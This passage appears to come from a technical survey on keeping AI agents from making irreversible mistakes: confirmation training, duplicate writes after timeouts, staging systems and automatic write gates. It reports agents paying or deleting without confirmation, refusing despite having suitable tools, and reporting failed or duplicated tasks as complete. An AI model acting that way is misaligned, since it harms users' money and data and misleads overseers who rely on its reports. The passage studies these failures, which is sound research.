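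## Training models to ask before an irreversible call

A developer can train the model itself to ask before it acts, instead of relying on written rules or a separate gate. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this in EffectWorld, their simulated office and shop. A small model learned to ask before almost every risky action in the office. But in the shop, whose tools it had never seen, the same training made it more likely to spend a customer's money without asking.

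### How EffectWorld checks a run

EffectWorld scores runs without a human or a language model as judge. A program called the verifier starts from a fresh copy of the simulated records, replays the agent's calls and uses the tools' declared effects to check three rules:

- The user must have confirmed a proposal before any destructive call, which in EffectWorld includes emails and payments as well as deletions.
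- The agent must not repeat a write that is unsafe to repeat, such as sending an email.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

A run succeeds only if the agent follows all three rules, reaches the requested final state, tells the user the required facts and leaves everything else unchanged.

None of the three rules checks whether the user confirmed the right thing, so the headlamp run would pass them all. The verifier would still fail it, but only because the program that generates each task also records the correct result, which a gate in a real shop would not have.

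### Training on office tasks

Kovalenko and Redchych mainly used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,976 correct office runs and about 15,000 examples of tool use from public datasets, which took about ten hours on one GPU. Both before and after training, the model's instructions included the rules in words but not the tools' declared effects.

Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. Fine-tuning removed almost all of these unconfirmed calls and raised the success rate from 53% to 99%. On a harder set of 775 office tasks, with new kinds of request and six irrelevant tools, success rose from 52% to about 81% and rule violations again almost disappeared. So the model still asked when requests were unfamiliar, as long as the relevant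 tools stayed the same.

The first version of the model had a serious side effect that the office scores did not show. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals in which the assistant said it had no suitable tool, and the model learned to give these refusals even when it had the right tool. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calling, it answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without making the required call. Kovalenko and Redchych filtered out the refusals and trained a second version, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The results below are for the second version unless stated otherwise.

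### An unfamiliar shop

The shop has 17 tools, none of which shares a name with an office tool. Its irreversible actions are buying, cancelling and refunding. The model made only 7 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 tasks before the office training and 24 after it, even though its overall success rate rose from 74% to 83%.

Training reduced success most on purchases, from 75% to 32%, mainly because the trained model paid without asking. In one run, a trained model got the user's approval and placed the order, then placed it twice more when the user complained about the wording of its answer. The trained models also tended to change a delivery address without reading the order first, and their success on that task fell from 88% to 45% or less. With the new tools, the trained models therefore broke each of the three rules at least some of the time.

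Three other small models showed the same pattern. Unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B and from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini. These increases are harder to interpret because the untrained versions solved only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, and a model that can't place an order has no chance to skip the confirmation. Qwen3-4B is a better test because it could do most of the tasks before training.

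### Attempts to fix the problem

Kovalenko and Redchych think the model tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools. In their view, it had learned to ask before calling the tool that deletes an event, but nothing showed it that a tool for placing orders belonged in the same group. They changed the training to test this explanation, and tried several other changes with different aims.

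| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct runs | 83% | 24 |
| The same, with effect labels and some renamed tools | 84% | 19 |
| The same, with tasks whose necessary tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| The same, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |
| Fine-tuning, then more of the same (control) | 84% | 24 |
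| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 67% | 5 |

To test the explanation about names, they wrote each tool's effect into its description, much as MCP's hints label deployed tools. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office runs, so the model could rely less on any one name. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, but the reduction in violations per task was not statistically significant. Retraining another variant with a different random seed raised its unconfirmed calls from 16 to 53, so a drop of five is very weak evidence for the explanation. The test doesn't refute the explanation either, because two thirds of the office runs still used the original names.

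The explanation is incomplete even if it is right. The untrained model asked before most purchases without any training on office tools, so the count should have stayed near 7 if the new habit had merely failed to carry over. Fine-tuning must also have weakened a habit the model already had.

Preference training uses mistakes as well as correct runs. Kovalenko and Redchych built pairs of possible next steps from the same point in a run, one right and one wrong. In some pairs, the right step asks for confirmation and the wrong one makes the destructive call immediately. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the right step. The trained model made 5 unconfirmed calls in the shop, against 24 for a control trained for the same number of steps on correct runs alone. But its success rate was 67%, against 84% for the control.

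The number of unconfirmed calls falls when a model asks for confirmation more often, but also when it makes fewer calls. In an extreme case, Falcon3-3B averaged 0.01 calls per shop task after training that included tasks with a missing tool, down from 6.20 with ordinary fine-tuning. It broke none of the three rules and solved 17% of the tasks. The preference-trained Qwen3-4B was far more active, but part of its improvement may also come from making fewer calls. The share of destructive calls that lacked confirmation would be a better measure than the number.

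Another method, which lowers the probability of the wrong step, cut the count to 16. The examples of confirmation probably did not cause this drop. When the researchers kept these examples but removed the pairs that contrasted a tool call with a stock refusal, the count was 23, close to the control. When they trained on the refusal pairs alone, the count was again 16.

Teaching the model to decline unsuitable tools made the problem much worse. The training examples offered tools that were on the right topic but couldn't do the job, and taught the model to say so. On BFCL prompts that offered only unsuitable tools, it correctly declined 215 of 240, up from 180, so a developer who tested only this would have seen an improvement. In the shop, however, it made 64 unconfirmed calls, and its success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the training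 made the model better at choosing between calling and declining, but worse at the middle option of asking first.

### Mistakes that confirmation did not cure

In some of the remaining failures on the harder office tasks, the model chose the wrong person or record. When two contacts had the same first name, the first version of the trained model invited the wrong one in 22 of 45 meeting tasks, about the rate expected by chance. Neither that version nor any later one asked which person the user meant. In one recorded run, a trained model wrote the lookup and the next step together and took the first match.

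EffectWorld treats creating a meeting as an ordinary write, so its confirmation rule does not cover the invitation. If the rule treated the invitation as an external commitment, the agent would have to ask. But if the user knows two people called Anna, "Shall I invite Anna?" would not show which one the agent meant, so the question would need to include a surname or an email address.

The first version also deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 cases, although the user had given the date. The confirmation rule does apply here, but the simulated user follows a script and approves every proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong event. A real user might have noticed the wrong date if the question included it, but this experiment can't measure how often.

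When the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, the untrained model handled 75% of the tasks correctly and the trained one 19%. The version trained on tasks with a missing tool handled 58% correctly, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 42. The paper concludes that each decision, including asking which person the user means, needs its own correct examples, because punishing wrong guesses did not teach the model to ask.

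### Other training that rewards asking

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar gap between the training tasks and an outside test. They rewarded a model for calling tools directly on harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking first on sensitive ones. If C means that the model asked, A that it then made the call, and y that the simulated user said yes, the reward on a sensitive request is

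R = 1 if C and (A if and only if y), otherwise 0

multiplied by a score for correct formatting. The simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the model learns to accept a refusal, which EffectWorld's user never gives. But a random answer doesn't depend on whether the proposal is right, so it can't teach the model to propose the right thing.

Sha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model went from 0 to about 99% on their own test of sensitive requests. But its accuracy on BFCL-Live, which uses prompts contributed by real users, fell from 75.2% to 54.7%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way fell from 74.8% to 32.2%. These figures contradict their claim that general performance does not degrade significantly. The filtered EffectWorld model kept its accuracy on the same test, so such a loss isn't inevitable. Sha and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but their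 training data included many refusals, so their models may have learned to refuse too broadly, as the first EffectWorld version did.

*InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter phone agent on 975 screens where human annotators thought it should consult the user, such as logins, payments and file deletions. The training rewarded it for choosing to ask and for wording the question much as the annotators had. It asked correctly in 52.6% of test cases, against 5.8% for the best rival, but completed only 7.9% of the tasks. The researchers wrote every test instruction to require a question, so the results don't show how often the agent would interrupt needlessly.

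### Penalties for irreversible actions

A developer can also penalise unauthorised actions instead of rewarding questions. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small controller that tells an agent whether to ask, search, make a reversible change or commit to an irreversible one. They copied simulated runs at 1,036 decision points, forced each available action in turn and let the agent finish as usual. Each result received the score

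y = s − λc − ηr

where s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is 1 if the agent carried out an irreversible action without the required authorization. The weights λ and η set the size of the two penalties.

The controller raised the average task score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.02 to 0.06, but unauthorised irreversible actions increased in every evaluation of the final system where they were counted separately. Liu and colleagues call this a result about competence, not safety.

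Their training data suggest a reason. An unauthorised action occurred in 4.3% of the runs where the forced step was a question and in 3.7% of those where it was an irreversible action. The agent could ask one question, carry on as before and make the unauthorised call later, so the penalty gave the controller little reason to prefer asking. (The comparison is rough, because an irreversible action was available at only about a fifth of the decision points.)

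OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a narrower reward. In training, a simulated user edited the same files as the coding agent, and the agent earned a reward if it did not undo the user's changes. OpenAI also added an instruction to settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing. This trains the agent to leave other people's work alone more than it trains the agent to ask. The later GPT-5.5 still often failed to preserve the user's work in the test described earlier, so if OpenAI kept this training, it solved only part of the problem.

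### Whether safety habits can transfer

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) report more transfer in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* than EffectWorld found. Their method, MOSAIC, lets the model write a short safety check before it acts or refuses. During training, another model picks the safer of two complete runs. They tested the trained models on benchmarks with different tools and tasks. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a close relative of the main EffectWorld model, the success rate of attacks planted in the user's prompt fell from 46% to 29%. Completion of harmless tasks in the same benchmark rose from 44% to 85%.

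The gains were uneven. Phi-4, which had refused too many harmless requests before training, refused fewer of them afterward, but more attacks succeeded against it. MOSAIC's tests measure harm and refusal, not whether a model asks for confirmation. A model can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but to recognise that a refund needs confirming, it has to know what the refund tool does.

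Training variety may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues trained on tasks drawn from a collection of 349 simulated environments, while EffectWorld's models learned about confirmation in one office. Kovalenko and Redchych propose renaming every tool in every run or adding another training domain. Either would test their explanation more strongly than renaming a third.

Larger models may also apply the habit more broadly. EffectWorld's models have at most 4 billion parameters, and its office tasks need only about two calls each. GPT-6 Astra did well in the tests described earlier, and OpenAI reports alignment improvements from the model's pre-training data to the grading of its runs during reinforcement learning. That description is too general to tell whether any of the training rewarded asking for confirmation.

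## When the agent cannot tell whether a write went through

An agent can get approval for a payment, submit it correctly and still not know whether any money has moved. Suppose it calls a payment service to settle a €200 invoice, and the call times out. The request may never have arrived. The service may have paid the invoice, but its reply got lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the payment will go through in a minute or two. The agent gets the same error in all three cases.

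Trofimov and Novikov describe such cases in a notation that separates what happens in the world from what the software running the agent knows about it. The timed-out payment begins like this:

```
attempt(a1, pay)
observe(a1, unknown)
```

The agent has made attempt a1 at the operation "pay" and has no reliable information about the outcome. If the payment went through, the full history also contains externalize(a1, e1), which means that the attempt had an effect, e1, in the outside world. The agent cannot see that line. The table lists what it can do next, where commit(order) declares the whole order complete, abort(order) abandons it, and cmp(c1, a1) compensates for the first attempt with a refund.

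| Choice | Next event | If the payment went through | If it never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the payment | attempt(a2, pay) | The supplier gets €400 | Correct |
| Assume success | commit(order) | Correct | The order counts as complete, but the invoice is unpaid |
| Refund | cmp(c1, a1) | The refund offsets the payment | The agent gets back money that nobody paid |
| Give up | abort(order) | The payment survives an abandoned order | No harm |
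| Wait | None | The question stays open | The question stays open |

Waiting is the only choice that can't go wrong, but it never settles the invoice. A refund is safe if the refund tool first checks that the payment exists, because the result then doesn't depend on the agent's guess about whether the payment went through.

### Why looking first is not enough

An agent that cannot tell whether a payment went through can list recent payments and pay again only if that payment is missing. This works if the payment has already gone through and the list is up to date, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that it cannot work every time.

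The proof compares a lost request, which the service never carries out, with a slow request, which it carries out δ after the timeout. Let λ be the time a change takes to appear in the list. Suppose the agent's method always gets the invoice paid within a time T when the request is lost. The agent must then resend the payment by T, because the invoice can't get paid any other way. If δ is greater than T + λ, everything the agent sees before resending is the same in both cases, so it also resends when the request is slow, and the original goes through afterward. For example, an agent that always resends within five minutes can still pay twice if the original is stuck for ten, however often it checks the list.

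A more capable model would have the same problem, because the agent has no information that shows whether the payment went through. An agent can avoid paying twice by never resending, but then it leaves some invoices unpaid. It can also wait before checking the list of payments, provided the service guarantees that no request takes longer than some time Δ. If a payment is still not on the list after Δ + λ, it did not go through. Li notes that few services publish such a guarantee.

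### What the service can supply

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when an agent may resend a write:

AdmitRetry = ProtectedReplay ∨ ∀w ∈ W [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

The agent may resend a write if the service guarantees that a repeat has no second effect, or if everything the agent has seen establishes that the original attempt has ended and left no effect. An empty list of payments does not establish either condition.

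An idempotency key lets the agent retry a payment without paying twice. The agent creates a unique label, such as "invoice-3312", and sends it with the payment request. The service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again, so it doesn't matter whether the original or the retry arrives first. The agent can keep resending the request with the same label until it gets an answer.

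The agent must include an idempotency key in its first attempt, because adding one only to the retry doesn't stop a keyless original that is still in the queue. The retry must carry the same key and the same details, and arrive before the service deletes the key, which happens after 24 hours in the *RetryBench* scenario. MCP's idempotent hint can't replace the key because it doesn't supply one.

A status query can prove that the original request ended without taking effect. It has to report on that particular request and distinguish "failed and will not run later" from "still pending", which an ordinary search cannot do. In November 2025, MCP added an experimental feature that gives the client a handle for checking on a long-running task. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reply containing the handle can also get lost, which leaves the client unsure whether the task was created.

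Getting a quote and then placing an expiring hold reduces the harm a lost reply can do. Asking for a price is a read, so the agent can repeat it freely. If the reply to a hold request gets lost, the agent can place another hold, and the worst result is a spare reservation that soon lapses. Confirming the hold is still a write, and its reply can also get lost. But if the service accepts only one confirmation per hold, the agent can safely retry with the same hold number, which acts as an idempotency key.

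### Five anomalies that need no lost reply

Trofimov and Novikov catalog eight anomalies. Three occur when the agent acts without knowing whether a write went through: a duplicated effect, a missing effect in a task the agent declares complete, and a refund issued blindly. The other five can occur even when every reply arrives.

| Anomaly | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue | A non-refundable ticket remains after the agent abandons the trip | A quote, a hold or a cancellation that really works |
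| Premature externalization | A job offer goes out, and then a manager refuses approval | Keeping the letter back until approval |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that a rejected alternative plan had reserved | Tracking which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible versions of one document | A rule for the order of changes |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

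The overspent trip from earlier, with its €900 flight and €700 hotel on a €1,500 budget, is a case of residue:

```
attempt(a1, book_flight)   externalize(a1, e1)   €900
attempt(a2, book_hotel)    externalize(a2, e2)   €1,600 in total
abort(trip)                over budget
cmp(c2, a2)                the hotel refunds €700
survives(e1)               the airline refunds nothing
```

Neither a key nor a status query would help, because the agent knows what happened. Booking one item at a time might not help either. If the agent buys the flight first, it has €600 left, finds that the hotel costs €700, and is stuck with the same ticket. If it books the refundable hotel first, it has €800 left when it sees the €900 fare, but it can still cancel the hotel. Getting both price quotes before booking would avoid the problem in either order.

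The catalog leaves out planning errors, such as booking a trip to the wrong city. The headlamp refund was also a planning error, because it went through exactly once but on the wrong order.

### Faults injected around a write

Li tested agents on these faults in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents' instructions were to perform every action exactly once. In each faulted run, the sandbox triggered a fault at one chosen write. A program then counted duplicates in a ledger of everything the services had done. The table gives the results for six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

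| Fault | What the agent sees | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The write succeeds and the reply gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The write succeeds and the service reports an error | Server error | 8% |
| The write goes through 90 seconds late | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% |

When the frontier models could look up whether a write had gone through, they nearly always did so before resending it. Two weaker models did much worse, making duplicate writes in 18% of runs where the reply was lost and 47% of runs where the error was misleading.

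The 74% should not count against the agents, because they sent the request once, saw it succeed and had no reason to suspect a problem. Eight of the nine models tested had a rate of 74% or 75%, as expected if the result depends on the service, not the model.

The 56% does reflect the agents' choices, although those choices usually looked sensible. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post, got a timeout, found no such post in the listing and published it again. The original then appeared as well. Rates for late writes still varied by model, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In a similar run, Astra asked a human operator and avoided the duplicate. Asking works partly because of the delay it adds. Li's simulated operator always knows the truth, but also takes 15 minutes to reply, by which time a write that is 90 seconds late has gone through.

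The frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to look them up (13%) than when they could check a list (28% to 31%). They asked the operator in 87% of runs when they had no list, but usually relied on the list when they had one, even if the write was still pending.

Li then let every write accept an idempotency key and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of the faulted runs, and the overall duplicate rate for the four models in this test fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry.

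Waiting worked well only against short delays. When every late write took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave exactly-once results in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Idempotency keys gave 92% in under a minute.

These duplicate rates may understate the rates in ordinary use, because few users tell an agent to do everything exactly once, as Li's prompt did. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults where a lookup could show whether the write had gone through, mostly among the weaker models. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Some of those agents had no way of knowing about the duplicate, but a person who read only the final report would have had no reason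 to check for one.

### Retries by software around the model

Many client libraries automatically resend failed requests before the model sees an error. When Li added such retries, the share of faulted runs with exactly-once results fell from 72% to 50%, because whenever the reply to an ordinary write was lost, the retry duplicated the write.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) propose a more careful wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear reply, it waits, then compares the records with a full description of the intended result. The comparison returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper resends the call with the same key only if the result is "false". They report fewer duplicates and similar task success on two simulated tasks. However, the printed algorithm returns "failure" after its last retry without reading the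 reply. Because they allowed only one retry, an agent following the printed version could be told that a successful retry had failed and try again.

Li tried a similar wrapper without keys on four models. It raised the rate of exactly-once writes from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and did not improve it for the others, which already checked before resending. GPT-6 Sol did worse on late writes with a fuller version, in which it was told that the software would verify before any retry. Sol asked the operator in 3% of those runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

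Idempotency keys also do nothing at services that ignore them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task with and without a fault, to separate agents that recover badly from agents that can't do the task. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the fault-free runs, but recovered in only 47% of the matching runs where the reply to a completed write was lost. Simple retrying left duplicates in 53% of all faulted runs. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve test services honoured them. At those three, keys prevented every duplicate.

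Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred. All the methods did about equally well when it occurred before the write began, but simple retries, keys on individual calls and a local log of past calls all failed when it occurred partway through a write with several parts.

An agent can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues used *RetryBench* to give GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out call and its valid key, and the model reused the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid one in only 10 of 40 trials. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid one in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may exaggerate the problem, but it supports Li's advice that software should assign one key to each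 operation and keep it there.

### When the agent's own code fails midway

An agent can repeat a write even if no reply gets lost. Many agents write short programs that make several calls. If the third call fails after the first two have taken effect, an agent that fixes the bug and reruns the whole program will repeat those two. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for such cases in 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. The failures came from errors in the agents' own code and were not injected.

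An automatic scan of the code found 1,897 failed programs with at least one write before the line that failed. In 70.6% of them, the agent issued those writes again. The scan did not check what changed in the apps. Repeating a write can also be correct, as when an agent has emptied a shopping cart and needs to add the same product again.

To measure harm, Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 sampled cases and compared the databases before and after. They confirmed that 145 of the failed programs had changed data, and could judge what followed in 143 of them. In 30 of those 143, the agent then did something the task did not allow, and it repaired none of the 30 by the end of the run. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the share of cases with a disallowed action is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

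Twenty of the 30 cases were duplicates. In four others, the agent deleted existing user data, for example by emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run. In the remaining six, it made a wrong new write, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that looked for repeated calls would have caught 75% of the duplications in the sample but only 41% of all the harm.

Nearly all the confirmed cases behind the 24.6% involve the shopping app, and more than half came from a single setup of the model gpt-oss-20b, so the figure is not a rate for current agents in general. Some of the wrong orders may also be mistakes the agent would have made without the failure.

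Keys helped less here than in Li's sandbox. In a pilot with 17 cases, gpt-oss-20b had to give each write a key, and a wrapper returned the stored result for any repeated key. Six continuations were harmful without the wrapper and five with it. When the wrapper also blocked every write that did not go through it, seven were harmful. The model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. In Li's tests, agents resending a late write kept the original key 432 times and changed it twice. Most of those models were stronger, and they were repeating a single call instead of rewriting a program.

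Software could instead compute the key from the contents of the call. On the recorded cases, this would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, most of them harmless, it would also have matched writes that the task required, so it could have blocked legitimate work. The contents alone can't show whether two identical calls are one operation or two. Mansoor and colleagues add a time window, but two genuine payments of the same amount within one window would still count as one.

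### Holding effects back until the task resolves

Staging systems avoid much of this clean-up by releasing effects only after the task has succeeded. Atomix, built by Mohammadi and colleagues, runs reversible calls at once and records how to undo them. It holds an irreversible call, such as an email, in an adapter (a small piece of code around the tool) and reports it to the agent as queued. Once the agent has made all its calls, Atomix seals the transaction so that no more can be added. It then waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive, and sends the email. If the task fails, it discards the email and undoes the other calls as a saga would.

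Mohammadi and colleagues injected timeouts and double deliveries, as well as faults before a call, after the call took effect but before the reply arrived, and during an undo step. On 30 retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, the agent with Atomix finished 57% without duplicates or leftovers, while an unprotected agent finished none. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work reached 53%, which is too close to Atomix's result to tell the two apart on 30 tasks.

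The advantage is clearer for emails. In 500 trials where the task failed and the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200 and a saga sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. It needs about 17 lines of code for each tool, and those lines have to be correct. When the researchers deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

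Chen and colleagues tested Cordon, with its shadow copy and outbox, on 45 workflows that each led to a risky effect, such as sending out data derived from a password. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. The team built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is little evidence of how it handles other risks. When a person approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. Rolling back a failed step took about 4 milliseconds.

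Staging a write delays the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If Cordon sends an email from its outbox and crashes before recording the result, it can't tell whether the email went out, the same problem the agent with the unpaid invoice had. Cordon doesn't resend without evidence that the first attempt failed, and it leaves a record for someone to review. This avoids duplicates but risks an email never being sent. Atomix can prevent duplicates within one running program, but Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once results across several machines.

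When a task has two irreversible effects, the second may fail after the first has gone out. Software that calls the tools can prevent this only if the tools let it prepare both effects and then commit them together. Staging also doesn't suit an agent that needs a reply before it can continue. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to send its offer to learn the answer.

Neither system's own rules would have caught the headlamp refund. Atomix could have held the $60 until the end of the conversation, but would then have paid it out because no call had failed and no other work conflicted with the refund. Atomix lets developers add a content check just before release, but they have to write it themselves.

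## Automatic checks placed only before writes

Holding a write back prevents a mistake only if something examines the write before releasing it. In a write gate, code or a model automatically checks each write just before it runs, while read-only calls go straight through. The check can use a larger model, a set of questions drawn from the company's policy, or a few fixed rules.

Besides being harmless, reads supply the evidence that the checker needs, which *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives as a reason not to check them. The paper's agent operates a computer, and its gate still has a lot to check because every click, keystroke and page change counts as a write. An agent with named tools makes fewer writes, so its gate can examine each one more carefully.

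### How the benchmarks score a run

Most of the tests below use *τ²-Bench*, *VitaBench* (2025) or *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). In all three, a run either succeeds completely or fails.

| Benchmark | Tasks in these tests | What decides success | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Airline and Retail | 50 and 114 | The final database, and any facts the agent had to tell the customer | Mostly code |
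| τ²-Bench Telecom | 114 | Whether the customer's phone service works at the end | Code |
| VitaBench Delivery | 100 | The whole conversation, judged against a list of criteria | A language model |
| AutomationBench | 600 | The final records in simulated business apps | Code |

In the Telecom domain of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer operates her own phone, and the agent has to talk her through the repairs. Researchers often report the benchmark's results as pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts, so a single failure is enough to exclude a task.

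Airline rewards caution, as the tests of POLAR suggested. *Veritas* (2026) found that the reference solution changes nothing in the database in 24 of Airline's 50 tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) likewise counts 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the request and 26 in which it has to act. A gate that blocks too many writes can score better on the first group and worse on the second, and the overall score doesn't show the difference.

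VitaBench's grader reads a conversation in overlapping segments and never withdraws credit for a criterion once the agent has met it. In principle, an agent could later undo its own work without losing the point. AutomationBench is stricter about side effects and checks for actions the agent must not take, such as emailing the whole company instead of one person. Its tasks are also much harder. When the benchmark was released in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 9.9% of the private tasks.

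All these scores contain some noise. τ²-Bench reports that the simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, made the task impossible in 13% of the Airline conversations reviewed, 12% of the Retail ones and 6% of the Telecom ones. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task whose key requires the agent to quote $1,628 for a customer's remaining trips. The right answer is $708, because the key's total includes two trips the customer has just asked to cancel.

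Scores from different studies are not comparable. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.5% on Retail for Claude Opus 4.6, while Wang and colleagues report 80.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters. Only comparisons within one study, with and without the gate, are informative about the gate's effect.

### SpecAgent, where a large model reviews a small one

In the system described at the start, which Wang and colleagues call SpecAgent, a small model (Qwen3.5-4B) drafts steps up to the first write, and a model about a hundred times larger (Qwen3.5-397B) then reviews the draft. If a draft reaches six steps without a write (eight on AutomationBench), the software accepts it without review and starts a new draft.

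In a review, the large model reads the history and the draft in one pass and reports how many steps it accepts, counting from the start. It accepts a step if the step is justified, even if it would have chosen a different one. If it accepts the whole draft, the write runs. Otherwise, the software discards the first rejected step and all later ones, which may depend on it. The large model then supplies one corrected step, which runs without another review.

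In the headlamp run, the first six steps are five reads and a question to the customer. SpecAgent would accept them without a review, including the mistake at step 4. They would still be in the history when the large model reviewed the refund at step 11. The model could detect that the customer's profile lists order 7188, which nobody has opened, and replace the refund with a lookup. But it is instructed to look for a wrong identifier, amount or date, and everything in this refund matches what the customer confirmed.

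| Benchmark | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | Large-model calls per run, alone and in SpecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 13.8 and 3.1 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 13.1 and 3.1 |
| VitaBench Delivery | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 21.9 and 8.2 |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 17.4 and 11.8 |

SpecAgent closed the whole gap between the two models on Airline, 89% of it on Retail, 75% on VitaBench and 44% on AutomationBench. Runs took between 41% and 69% as long as with the large model alone, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. Total computation rose by between 30% and 87%, because the large model has to reprocess the history for its reviews and repairs.

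The Airline result is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between SpecAgent and the large model runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points, and the two models are only 6 points apart to begin with, so the reviews may have closed all of that gap or hardly any of it.

On Retail, Wang and colleagues also had the large model review every draft, including those that contained only reads. In a separate test, they had it review replies to the customer as well as writes. Either change more than tripled the large model's calls, made runs slower than with the large model alone, and lowered the success rate. They don't explain the lower success rate, but one possibility is that each extra review is another chance to discard good work. The result doesn't show that reads need no checking, because in the standard setup the large model's input includes all the earlier reads whenever it reviews a write.

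Wang and colleagues also tested a system that runs all its calls, including writes, on the real database. They adapted the released code of Speculative Actions, which guesses the customer's next message and starts working on the guess. It scored 72.0% on Airline and 48.5% on Retail, lower than the small model scored alone. The researchers did not trace the cause, but writes based on wrong guesses probably account for part of the loss.

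### What else could explain SpecAgent's results

In SpecAgent, the large model that reviews steps also writes the repairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of checking. On VitaBench, it rejected something in about 77% of its reviews, so it usually wrote the next step. On AutomationBench, about three quarters of the reviews led to a separate turn in which it wrote the next step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a better model write the steps at important moments.

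Two more Retail experiments complicate that explanation. In one, the reviewer accepted only the exact steps it would have taken itself, so the large model rewrote more of the run. Success fell to 82.5%, only about two points above the small model alone. In the other, the reviewer had to write every repair in a separate turn instead of including it in its verdict, and success fell to the same level. The large model wrote more in both experiments, but this did not help, so the way it reviews and repairs a draft must matter too.

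The software also holds two kinds of steps that aren't ordinary writes: transfers to a human agent on τ²-Bench and the agent's final message on AutomationBench. Wang and colleagues describe that message as the graded answer, but AutomationBench grades only the records in the apps. Holding the message gives the large model a last chance to notice unfinished work. Shepard and Salimans found that three leading models declared success in 72% to 91% of their failed runs, often after processing only part of a list. This final check may explain part of SpecAgent's 3.7-point gain over the small model on AutomationBench.

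Wang and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer rejected a correct write. On the tasks that the small model solved in all three of its own attempts, SpecAgent succeeded in 94.8% of Airline runs and 96.2% of Retail runs. The large model alone did about as well, with 96.9% and 96.7%, so false alarms cannot have caused many failures on these easy tasks.

### JevAct, where a policy becomes code and questions

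*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate built from a company's written policy. Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy. For each write tool, it then prepares a list of yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a short program that checks the records.

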